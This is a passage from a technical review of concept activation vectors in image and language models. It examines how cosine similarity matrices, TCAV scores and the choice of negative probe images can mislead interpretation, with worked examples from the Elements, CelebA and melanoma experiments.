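Erogullari and colleagues interpret a cosine near 0 as a sign of "orthogonality and independence". Such a cosine means the two directions are nearly orthogonal by definition, but it does not establish independence, because the cosine does not depend on how the activations are spread along those directions.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 1 and 4. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. An input's score on a direction is the dot product of its activation with that direction, so the scores are the sum and the difference of the entries. Their covariance is 1 − 4 = −3 and each has a variance of 5, so their correlation is −3/5 = −0.6. An input that scores high on one direction tends to score low on the other, even though their entry in the similarity matrix is 0.

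Now replace the second direction by (4, −1). The covariance of the scores is 4 − 4 = 0, so they are uncorrelated, but the cosine is

$$\frac{4 - 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{17}} = 0.51$$

A cosine matrix would flag this pair and pass the other, although the other pair's scores are the ones that vary together. The covariance of two scores is $v_1^\top \Sigma\, v_2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It is proportional to the dot product for every pair of vectors only if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the activations vary equally in all directions. A second table with the correlations of the scores takes little computation and can be placed beside the cosines.

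Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. If one score is symmetric around zero and another is its square, their correlation is 0, but the first determines the second. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) similarly show that a linear classifier's output can depend on a concept even when the classifier's weights are perpendicular to the concept's vector. They therefore test statistical dependence directly. They also distinguish overall dependence from dependence that remains once other concepts are known, a distinction that a table of pairwise cosines or correlations cannot show. For example, the output for "dog" may depend on "stick" overall but not once "tail" and "paws" are known.

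### A different measure of angle

A more basic objection to cosines is that angles depend on the coordinates, and a network's outputs don't fully determine its coordinates. Many image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the output of such a unit by 3 and dividing the weights that use it by 3 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But if that unit is the second coordinate, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their cosine changes from 0 to −0.8.

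*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proved a stronger version of this for the last step of a language model. The model represents the text so far by a vector $\lambda$ and each possible next word by an "unembedding" vector $\gamma$, and it turns the dot products $\lambda^\top \gamma$ into probabilities. Applying any invertible linear transformation to all the word vectors, and its inverse transpose to the text vectors, leaves every probability the same. The cosines between word vectors can change, so the training objective alone gives them no particular meaning.

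They proposed choosing the measure of angle by its consequences. Two concepts are "causally separable" if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. Park and colleagues require such concepts to be perpendicular, and they assume that among words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, separable concepts are unrelated: whether a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man. From this they derived a replacement for the dot product,

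$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. They call it the causal inner product. It amounts to rescaling the space so that the word vectors vary equally in all directions, and then computing ordinary cosines. It is also closely related to filters. Multiplying a concept's direction by the inverse covariance turns a pattern into a filter, and the new cosine between two concepts equals the correlation between the outputs of their filters. A zero in the new matrix therefore does mean that two scores are uncorrelated, at least across the vocabulary.

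They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each concept they averaged the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", using 4 to 63 pairs. Under the new measure, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and related concepts formed blocks, one for verb forms and another for pairs of languages. Some of the smaller overlaps also made sense. For example, capitalization overlapped with most of the language pairs but not with the French and Spanish pair, whose languages have similar rules for capital letters.

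Ordinary cosines worked better than expected in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were roughly perpendicular anyway. Jiang and colleagues offer their theory of gradient descent as an explanation for this sort of result. But the vector for common versus rare words had high ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts, and the vector for English to French had low ones with the other language pairs. The causal inner product corrected both errors. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still worked. Whether ordinary cosines are good enough seems to depend on the model.

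There are good reasons for caution about the new measure. Park and colleagues' assumptions allow a whole family of inner products, and they admit to having no principle for choosing this one. The orthogonality they report is also weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted online, argues that it occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is expected in a space of 4,096 dimensions once all directions vary equally, because the chance level of cosine similarity there is only 0.016. The blocks of related concepts are harder to explain this way.

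*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the causal inner product to put texts and words into one space. But researchers don't agree on which changes of coordinates should count as harmless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Ordinary cosine similarity suits a version that treats representations as the same only if they differ by rotation and uniform scaling, since these leave all angles unchanged.

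Park and colleagues did not study the activations of middle layers, which have no vocabulary to supply a covariance. An analyst can use the covariance of the layer's own activations instead and compute the similarity matrix with and without this covariance. This extrapolates from their result, and a stable inverse requires many more examples than dimensions. If two concepts overlap under only one of the two measures, the overlap may be due to the choice of coordinates.

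## Experiments on networks trained with known concept associations

Nobody knows how much two concepts should overlap in a network trained on ordinary photographs, so the cosine between their vectors can't be checked against a correct value. Some researchers therefore build datasets in which they choose which concepts occur together. Nicolson and colleagues made one called Elements, a collection of computer-generated drawings that includes the red triangles described earlier.

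### The Elements dataset

Each image contains four objects, and each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. Size, brightness and position also vary. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). Every combination of two or three concepts is a class, for example "striped triangles" or "spotted blue squares", which makes 69 classes. An image belongs to a class if at least one of its objects fits that class. To recognize striped triangles, the network has to detect that the same object is both striped and a triangle, since an image may contain a striped circle and a spotted triangle but no striped triangle.

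Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network with six convolutional layers on each of three versions of this dataset:

- In the *independent* set, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In the *one-way* set, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- In the *inseparable* set, every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red.

The restrictions also remove classes, such as "red circles" from the one-way set and "blue triangles" from the inseparable set. Counting the remaining combinations gives 57 classes for the one-way set and 49 for the inseparable set. The three networks therefore differ in their tasks as well as their images.

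### How the matrix changed

In the similarity matrices, the cosine similarity between the vectors for red and triangle increased with the strength of the planted association. It was not positive in the independent network, slightly positive in the one-way network, and close to each concept's self-similarity in the inseparable network.

Colours had negative cosines with one another, and so did other concepts that exclude each other. Nicolson and colleagues think the network has learned that a red object can't be blue or green, and that the red vector therefore also means "not blue" and "not green". They found weaker negative cosines in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, five shapes and three textures. The average cosine within each group varied roughly with the number of concepts in it.

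The value of −1/(k−1) derived earlier for exclusive concepts predicts this pattern even if the network represents all colours in perpendicular directions. It also predicts no change for textures, because both versions have three of them. Only entries clearly below this value would suggest that training moved the colour directions further apart.

Nicolson and colleagues also tested for entanglement by taking the dot products of the red and triangle vectors with the activations of red images, triangle images and random images. In the independent network, triangle images scored about the same as random images on the red vector, and red images scored about the same as random images on the triangle vector. In the other two networks, red and triangle images both scored higher than random images on both vectors. These results agree with the cosines, but they are not fully independent confirmation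 because both measurements depend on the same kind of probe images.

### The network or the probe images

A positive image for "red" contains four red objects, with shapes and textures that occur with red in that version of the dataset. In the one-way set, all four are triangles. Even a perfect triangle detector would give such an image a high score, so the high scores of red images on the triangle vector don't count against that vector. To a lesser degree, high scores of triangle images on the red vector are also expected, since triangles in this set are red more often than other objects are.

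The problem is worst in the inseparable set, where the positive images for "red" and for "triangle" all show four red triangles. Both vectors estimate the same thing, so their cosine would be close to their self-similarity in any network, including an untrained one or one trained on the independent set. The highest cosine between red and triangle in the three matrices is therefore not evidence about the network. It does correctly indicate a bad label, because nothing in these probe images favours "red" over "triangle".

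The additive model from the previous section gives a rough prediction for the one-way set. Suppose the network represents colours and shapes along perpendicular directions, and the permitted combinations are about equally common. Difference-in-means vectors for red and triangle, made from these probe images, would have a cosine of about 0.8 or higher, whatever the relative strength of the colour and shape effects. Nicolson and colleagues found only a small positive cosine, probably because they used trained classifiers. Their random negative images contain green and blue triangles, so training discourages the red classifier from relying on shape. The probe images could still easily account for the whole rise in cosine from the independent to the one-way network, and differences in means would probably have shown a much larger rise.

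The networks may have changed too. In the inseparable set, no class depends on the difference between red and triangle, so training gives the network no reason to keep them apart. To separate this effect from that of the probe images, an experimenter would have to vary the training set and the probe set independently:

| | Probe images with red objects of every shape | Probe images in which only triangles are red |
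|---|---|---|
| **Network trained on the independent set** | baseline | baseline plus effect of the probe images |
| **Network trained on the one-way set** | baseline plus effect of the network | both effects |

Nicolson and colleagues filled in the top left and bottom right cells. The other two need only new vectors for the two existing networks, and Elements can generate a thousand images in about four seconds. If the cosine between red and triangle stayed near its baseline in the bottom left cell, its rise in the bottom right cell would be due to the probe images. If it rose equally in both cells, the network would be responsible.

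The negative images should follow the same rule as the positive ones, because the network in the bottom row has not seen red squares in training and may respond to them erratically. Each row also needs several networks, since a single one can't show how much the cosine varies between training runs. Networks should be compared by the entries of their matrices rather than by the vectors themselves. As *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) explains, separately trained networks may represent the same information in different bases, so a cosine between vectors from two networks may mean little. If the bases differ only by a rotation, the cosines within each network are still comparable.

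No published experiment appears to have filled in all four cells, though some have varied either the probe images or the associations in the training images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), by Ramaswamy and colleagues, kept the network fixed and changed the probe images, using one of two collections of labelled photographs. It compared concept vectors and also tested a method that names each neuron after the concept it responds to most. Of 123 neurons, 69 received very different names from the two collections, and only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both concepts. Changing only the probe images can therefore change a neuron's label considerably. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), by Hermann and Lampinen, varied the associations in the training images, but it measured how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the activations and did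 not compare directions.

### A disputed TCAV score

Nicolson and colleagues then tested how the overlap affects TCAV scores. They chose the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. In the independent network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers, as they should. In the one-way network, "red" also had a high score.

They call this score misleading. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of these correctly. They conclude that the network probably doesn't use red for this class, and that the score is high only because the red vector overlaps with the triangle vector.

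A short calculation shows that this can happen. Suppose the red vector is $e_{\text{red}} + c\, e_{\text{tri}}$, where $c$ is a small positive number, and let $g$ be the gradient of the "striped triangles" output. The slope along the vector is

$$g \cdot e_{\text{red}} + c\,(g \cdot e_{\text{tri}})$$

If the network ignores red, the first term is zero. The second term is positive whenever a step towards "triangle" raises the output. TCAV counts only the sign of the slope, so the score for red is then as high as the score for triangle, no matter how small $c$ is. The small positive cosine in the one-way network would be enough to produce this effect.

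But the accuracy on the test images can't rule out that the network uses red. Every striped red object in the one-way set is a triangle, so a network could recognize green and blue striped triangles by their shape and red ones by their colour without making a mistake. Such a network would produce false positives on striped red squares, but the test set contains no such squares. The 2,374 images are even less informative because they all contain a striped triangle, so they can reveal only misses.

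An experimenter could settle the question by taking an image without triangles, changing a striped square from green to red, and checking whether the output for "striped triangles" rises. Nicolson and colleagues report no such test. Kim and colleagues ran a similar one earlier, in the original work on TCAV. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong at different rates, then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If accuracy remained high, the network had relied on the picture. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also suggests using data in which only the concept of interest changes, because a concept vector by itself doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

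In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind on simpler images. Each image showed one red or green bar, and a small network had to decide whether it was horizontal or vertical. The researchers varied how closely colour followed orientation in training. They then changed only the colour of the bars in the test images and measured the average change in the network's output, which can be at most 1.

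| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Effect of changing the colour | TCAV score for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The top row supports Nicolson and colleagues, since colour had a high score even though the network ignored it. The network did use colour in the other rows. The second row is the most similar to the one-way set. In that row, a green bar is almost certainly vertical but a vertical bar is often red, just as a red object in Elements must be a triangle but a triangle can be another colour. So a one-way association was enough to make this network use colour. The TCAV scores in the second and third rows are the same, so they don't measure how much the network used colour.

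Hermann and Lampinen's results also support both interpretations. They trained image networks on pictures of a single object and controlled how its shape, colour and texture were related. When shape and colour both predicted the class perfectly, the networks favoured colour. In AlexNet, an older image network, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the activations. Shape was considerably harder to decode, and in some layers it was harder to decode than before training. A network could therefore plausibly use red as a shortcut for "triangle". But when only one feature predicted the class perfectly and another was merely correlated with it, training usually left the correlated feature unchanged or weakened it. Red is likewise only correlated with the class "striped triangles", although the network also needs red for other classes.

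TCAV can give a high score even when a concept has no association with the class. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on similar images of bars, with colour and orientation unrelated. The network classified every test image correctly, yet the TCAV score for colour was significant in two of three layers. Pahde and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional case where the concept's direction is perpendicular to the direction the model uses, so the correct slope is zero. The difference-in-means vector gave zero, but the result from a classifier's weights depended on the direction of unrelated noise. Nicolson and colleagues also used classifiers, but red had no high score in their independent network, so the high score in their one-way network probably has to do with the association.

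*E-TCAV* (2026) takes the opposite view of a similar case. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, over 99% of people with blond hair wear no necktie. A network trained to predict hair colour might learn neckties as evidence against blond hair, so the paper treats a low TCAV score for neckties as approximately correct. Nicolson and colleagues would have reason to call the same score misleading. Deciding between these views requires testing the network by changing the necktie in a picture while keeping the hair the same. The high score for red in the one-way network is similarly ambiguous, and the evidence doesn't yet justify calling it misleading.

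### Planted directions

Elements lets researchers control which concepts occur together, but they don't know the directions along which the trained network represents those concepts. In other experiments, researchers generate activations without a network, from directions they have chosen, so they can compare the estimated vector with the true one.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, did this to find out why some concept vectors change a language model's behaviour more reliably than others. Each artificial activation is a sum

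$$x = \alpha v_0 + \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the true direction of the concept and the $v_i$ are background features, of which only a few are active at once. The coefficient $\alpha$ is slightly larger on average in positive examples than in negative ones. The background follows the same distribution in both. From 400 pairs of examples, they computed the difference in means $\mu$ and its cosine with $v_0$, which they call $\pi$. They used 300 combinations of dimension, number of features, overlap between features and number of active features. With five sizes of the gap in $\alpha$ and four random seeds, this made 6,000 runs.

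They wanted to know whether $\pi$ can be predicted without knowing $v_0$. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{+} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-}}$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations. Its rank correlation with $\pi$ was 0.91. With the number of active features it was −0.33, and with the largest overlap between true directions it was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

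The strong correlation with $\pi$ is what the noise model from the previous section would predict. With $n$ pairs, sampling error adds about $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{+} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-})/n$ to the squared length of $\mu$, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to $v_0$. This gives

$$\pi^2 \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n \cdot \text{SNR}}$$

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.005 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction, and a ratio of 0.05 to about 0.97. In the same model, the expected self-similarity is $\pi^2$, the square of this cosine. If noise were the only source of error, a self-similarity of 0.81 on the diagonal of a similarity matrix would mean a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction.

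Noise is the only source of error in this experiment because Bhattarai and Alhanai introduced no association between the concept and the background. A co-occurring background feature would turn $\mu$ away from $v_0$ but also lengthen $\mu$, so a wrongly labelled vector could have a high signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure overlap between the true directions, so it can't replace the off-diagonal entries of the similarity matrix.

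*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) made the true directions overlap by mixing a shared direction into each one. It tested sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without labels and reconstruct each activation from a few of them. Cosines with the true directions become harder to interpret when those directions are strongly correlated, because one learned direction can resemble several true ones. The same should apply to concept vectors. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.7, a vector that matches one of them perfectly also has a cosine of 0.7 with the other.

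Sparse autoencoders can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark with 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions. Autoencoders with 4,096 learned directions explained up to 71% of the variance in the activations, but only 7 to 9% of directions counted as matched, almost all of them among the most frequent. Even a perfect autoencoder of this size could have matched only a quarter of the planted directions. The autoencoders used the overlap between true directions to improve their reconstructions, much as a classifier can separate examples well with weights that point away from the concept.

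Planted directions also make it possible to compare estimated vectors with the true ones. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) did this for a network trained on artificial image representations built from three known concept directions. A table with estimated vectors as rows and true directions as columns needn't be symmetric, so it can show which of two similar vectors is contaminated. In the previous section's example of "red" and "round" with unequal effects, such a table would show that "red" is the wrong label.

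## Similarity matrices from classifiers of photographs and skin lesions

Nobody deliberately builds associations between concepts into ordinary photographs, so analysts mostly judge a similarity matrix made from them by whether its similarities make sense. Nicolson and colleagues made a matrix for a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of their probe images came from Broden, a collection with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. In the matrix, "field" was closest to "grass" and "earth", and "sidewalk" was closest to "bicycle", "road" and "hedge".

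The vector labelled "hedge" is the exception. The matrix led the researchers to check the hedge photographs, where they found a flaw in the probe images. Many of the hedges stood next to a path or road, so the vector probably also represents paths.

But the entries that look right may have the same cause. Photographs of fields usually contain grass, so a difference-in-means vector for "field" would include part of the effect of "grass" even if the network represented the two in perpendicular directions. People tend to look for an explanation only when an entry surprises them. An analyst could refit "hedge" with hedges that are nowhere near a path, and "field" with ploughed or snow-covered fields, and see which entries decrease.

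### Male and female blocks in CelebA

Every picture in CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs, has yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, so we can calculate how often the attributes occur together. Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair and made a pattern-CAV for each attribute, which for yes-or-no labels is the difference in means. They then put a matrix of the correlations between the labels beside a matrix of the cosines between the vectors.

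Both matrices contain the same two blocks, one for attributes associated with women and one for those associated with men. The rows for "heavy makeup", "wearing lipstick", "wavy hair" and "wearing earrings" are close together, and so are those for "male", "mustache", "goatee", "sideburns" and "wearing necktie". Attributes that often occur together have similar vectors, while attributes that rarely do, such as "mustache" and "heavy makeup", have vectors that point in opposite directions.

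Erogullari and colleagues attribute the blocks to correlations in the dataset. The additive model from earlier shows how far this explanation goes. Suppose the network represents all 40 attributes along perpendicular directions, and each attribute's own effect adds the same variance to the activations. The coordinates of an attribute's vector are then proportional to its row in the matrix of label correlations, $R$, and

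$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{(R^2)_{ij}}{\sqrt{(R^2)_{ii}\,(R^2)_{jj}}}$$

where $R^2$ is $R$ multiplied by itself. Take ten attributes in two groups of five, with correlations of 0.3 within a group and −0.3 between the groups. The formula gives cosines of 0.73 within a group and −0.73 between the groups. Moderate correlations turn into strong blocks because two attributes in one group also have the same correlations with the other eight attributes.

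This kind of vector would therefore make the two matrices similar in any case, so we learn little about the network from their similarity. Calculating the right-hand side from the labels and subtracting it from the measured cosines would be more informative. Large differences would point to overlap in the network, unequal effects, or something that the 40 labels leave out.

The blocks still matter to anyone who uses the vectors. Erogullari and colleagues made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a score among the pixels of a picture. "Blond hair" and "wearing necktie" are strongly negatively correlated in CelebA, and in the heatmap for each vector, the region showing the other attribute contributed negatively. A visible necktie therefore lowers a picture's score for "blond hair". Because the label doesn't fully describe what the vector measures, they went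 on to disentangle the vectors.

### Different vectors, different neighbours

The way analysts make the vectors can change which concepts look related. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, showed this for AlexNet, using concepts from Broden and the network's fifth convolutional layer. They trained two vectors for each concept wherever the labels allowed it. The segmentation vector had to mark the pixels that belong to the concept, and the classification vector had to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in the picture. The three closest concepts by cosine similarity were often different:

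| Concept | Segmentation vectors | Classification vectors |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52 |
| house | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the segmentation vectors tended to be close to vectors for things of the same category, and the classification vectors to vectors for parts of the same object. This is only a loose rule, since a path is not part of a house.

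The negative examples probably explain much of the difference. Fong and Vedaldi trained each segmentation vector only on pictures that contain the concept, so the negatives for "dog" were the pixels around the dog, and likewise for "cat". Both vectors contrast an animal with its surroundings, so they are similar. The negatives for the "dog" classification vector were pictures without dogs, including pictures of cats, which makes it less similar to the "cat" vector. Many pictures of dogs are also positive examples for "muzzle" and "paw", which makes the classification vectors for these three concepts more similar.

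A cosine of 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" therefore doesn't mean that AlexNet confuses the two animals. Neither column of the table is wrong, but an analyst who saw only one could easily assume that it alone showed which concepts are related in the network. Fong and Vedaldi also compared whole matrices of 501 concepts with WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, and with Word2Vec, a set of word vectors learned from text. The classification matrices agreed with both better than the segmentation matrices did.

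They also added and subtracted vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", which makes sense, but the cosine was only 0.17. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 channels, so the largest of 680 cosines with random directions would typically be about 0.2. The evidence of a relation is therefore that "sky" came first among hundreds of concepts, not the size of the cosine. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers chose their examples.

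### The melanoma classifier

The most detailed case of a failed label comes from skin cancer diagnosis. Yan and colleagues had used concept vectors for this task, but their dataset isn't public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar experiment. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma using ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion images. The model reached an AUROC of 0.91 on validation images.

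Twelve clinical concepts came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts labelled findings such as streaks and vascular structures (visible blood vessels). A finding can be regular or typical, irregular or atypical, or absent. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three more concepts by hand, namely rulers in the picture, dark corners, and dark borders, because the network might use them as shortcuts. They used 70 images per concept and 30 random seeds for the negative sets.

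Their first vectors for the clinical concepts, with random images as negatives, were barely better than guessing. They then tried images in which the finding was absent:

| Concepts | Negative images | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical findings | random | 50–65% |
| Clinical findings | finding absent | 60–75% |
| Ruler, dark corners, dark borders | without the feature | 80–90% |

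Seventy images per concept is not unusually few. *FastCAV* recommends at least 60, because accuracy stayed high above that number in its tests. But high accuracy does not ensure a stable direction. Accuracy on the training images would have been uninformative for Nicolson and colleagues. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a linear classifier separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts, because the activations had far more entries than there were images.

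The TCAV scores looked plausible even when the vectors were poor, so they were no evidence that the vectors were good. Irregular and atypical findings had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many of the scores agreed across layers, and the confounders often had no significant influence. Someone who saw only these scores might have concluded that the network works much as a human expert does. The scores looked similar for both kinds of negative images, although some of the vectors made with random negatives were no better than guessing.

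Nicolson and colleagues found another reason for doubt in the similarity matrix. With "absent" images as negatives, the vectors for opposite findings were often the most similar of all, although the researchers had expected them to have negative cosines, or at least to be less similar to each other than to the vectors for other concepts. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones, and zero or negative cosines with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

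They concluded that the vectors do not represent the concepts on their labels and declined to interpret the TCAV scores from either set of vectors. They suggested that the vectors are likely similar because the opposite findings share a negative set.

### Similar vectors with correct labels

The suggestion about the negative set is convincing, but it weakens the conclusion about the labels. "Regular vascular structures" means that the lesion has vascular structures and that they are regular. If the negatives are lesions without any vascular structures, the vector should represent both. The vector for irregular vascular structures should also represent the presence of vascular structures, so even two perfect vectors would overlap.

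To see how much, let $s$ be the effect of having vascular structures at all, and suppose that regularity adds $r$ and irregularity adds $-r$, with $s$ and $r$ perpendicular. The two vectors are $s + r$ and $s - r$, and their cosine is

$$\frac{\|s\|^2 - \|r\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|r\|^2}$$

This cosine is 0 if the effects of presence and regularity are equally long, and 0.6 if the effect of presence is twice as long. A cosine of 0.11 would mean that the effect of presence is slightly longer. Each vector would still have a cosine of 0.67 with its own direction of regularity, so both could contain a lot of information about the difference between regular and irregular.

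Mutual exclusion pushes concept vectors apart only when examples of one concept are among the negatives of the other. That happens with the colours in Elements but not with these vectors, because lesions with irregular vascular structures are never "absent" images. Net2Vec also contrasted dogs and cats each with a background that contained neither, which probably explains why their vectors are similar.

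The matrix does show that a reader could easily misunderstand the labels. Anyone who sees a high TCAV score for "irregular vascular structures" will probably think that irregularity matters to the network, when the presence of blood vessels might be enough. Comparing the two vectors' scores would help, because if only presence mattered, "regular vascular structures" should also have a high score for melanoma.

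The vectors may also encode melanoma. Irregular findings are more common in melanomas, and this network represents the difference between melanomas and other lesions well. Suppose that 60% of lesions with an irregular finding are melanomas, and 20% of lesions without it. A vector that perfectly separated melanomas from other lesions, but contained nothing about the finding, would still classify the finding correctly in 70% of a balanced test set, which is within the range that Nicolson and colleagues report. A step along that vector would also raise the melanoma output, so its TCAV score would be high.

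The percentages in this example are invented, but the analyst can easily check the possibility by adding a row for "melanoma" to the matrix, with melanomas as positives and other lesions as negatives. If the vectors for irregular findings are closer to "melanoma" than to anything else, that is a much better reason to doubt their labels than a cosine of 0.11 with their opposites.

### How much a cosine of 0.11 means

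The value of 0.11 is weak evidence on its own, because the chance level for random directions doesn't apply to vectors made from a small pool of images. That level is 0.003, far below 0.11, for a late layer of a ResNet-50, which has around 100,000 entries when flattened.

One reason is that different negative sets can contain the same images. Suppose two difference-in-means vectors consist entirely of noise, and each is computed from equally many positive and negative images. If the two negative sets have a share $f$ of their images in common, the expected cosine between the vectors is $f/2$. Two random draws of 70 images from a pool of 320 have about 22% in common, which gives a cosine of 0.11. With a pool of 800, it would be 0.04. The matrix formula leaves out pairs of vectors with the same random seed, but sets drawn with different seeds can still overlap. Vectors for regular and irregular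 vascular structures are particularly prone to this overlap because their negative sets come from the same pool of "absent" images.

Noise can also make a large overlap look small, and a study of chest X-rays shows how noisy medical concept vectors can be. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They trained each vector on 250 X-rays with a condition and 250 without it, using two large datasets, NIH and CheXpert. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they report these average cosines:

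| Vectors compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Both from NIH | 0.27 |
| Both from CheXpert | 0.22 |
| One from each dataset | 0.10 |
| One from each dataset, after averaging several vectors per dataset | 0.41 |
| An atelectasis vector and a random vector | 0.00 |

Even the first two values may be too high, because the averages may include each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. With ten vectors per dataset, including those cosines would give almost exactly these averages and their surprisingly large standard deviations of about 0.25. Without them, the averages would be only about 0.18 and 0.13.

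Maksudov and colleagues consider a cosine of 0.10 very high for a space with so many dimensions, and take it as a sign that the concept transfers from one dataset to the other. This value is well above the cosines with random vectors, which had a standard deviation of about 0.03. A better comparison would be with vectors from arbitrary splits of the same X-rays, which also reflect any features shared by all the images. The increase to 0.41 is more convincing, since averaging removes noise and leaves what the two datasets have in common.

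If the skin lesion vectors were as noisy, with self-similarities of about 0.2, correcting for noise would raise the cosine from 0.11 to 0.55. With self-similarities of 0.9, the correction would hardly change the cosine. The diagonal of the derm7pt matrix isn't enough to tell which case holds, because it doesn't show how much the vectors depend on which positive images were chosen, and 70 images are too few to split into halves for a reliable test.

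The ranking of a vector's neighbours is stronger evidence than the size of the cosine. By chance, a vector's opposite would be the closest of the 11 other clinical concepts about once in 11 times. Nicolson and colleagues often found that the opposite was closest, but only with the "absent" negatives, which supports their explanation that the negatives caused the similarity. However, the vectors made with random negatives were also the least accurate, and greater noise could have hidden the same pattern in them.

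The low accuracy seems a better reason than the matrix for rejecting the TCAV scores. A vector that classifies only 60 to 75% of images correctly could largely reflect other concepts, whichever vector it resembles. The three confounders had better accuracy, but their vectors still had problems. The vector for "dark borders" was strongest at the top of the picture, so it poorly represented borders elsewhere. Flipping the probe images at random raised the accuracy but changed this pattern only slightly. For "ruler", the influence on the melanoma output appeared positive in one layer and negative in another, although accuracy in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point.

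### Choosing the negatives to fit the label

If the vector for "regular vascular structures" should represent regularity, the obvious remedy is to use lesions with irregular vascular structures as negatives. Both sets then contain vascular structures, so their effect cancels. Kim and colleagues had already proposed such vectors, which they call relative CAVs, and used them for signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. When they had several related concepts, they used the pooled examples of the others as negatives for each one.

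Each choice of negatives gives the vector another meaning:

| Negative images | What the vector for "regular vascular structures" represents |
|---|---|
| Random lesions | How lesions with this finding differ from the usual mix |
| Lesions without vascular structures | Presence and regularity together |
| Lesions with irregular vascular structures | Regularity, plus anything else that differs between the two groups |
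| Lesions with irregular vascular structures and the same diagnosis | Regularity, with less influence from melanoma |

The remedy should be tested by a classifier's accuracy on held-out images, because the similarity matrix can't show whether it worked. Swapping the positive and negative sets reverses the vector, so "regular" and "irregular" would have a cosine of −1 whether or not the network represents regularity. If the classifier separates regular from irregular vascular structures no better than chance, either 70 images are too few or the layer has no usable direction for regularity. Nicolson and colleagues do not report this experiment.

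The matrix would be more useful with separate vectors for the two parts of the label. The first vector could contrast lesions that have vascular structures of any kind with lesions that have none, and the second could contrast regular vascular structures with irregular ones. The cosines of the original vector with these two would show which part dominates. Noise would lower both cosines, so their relative size matters more than their absolute size.

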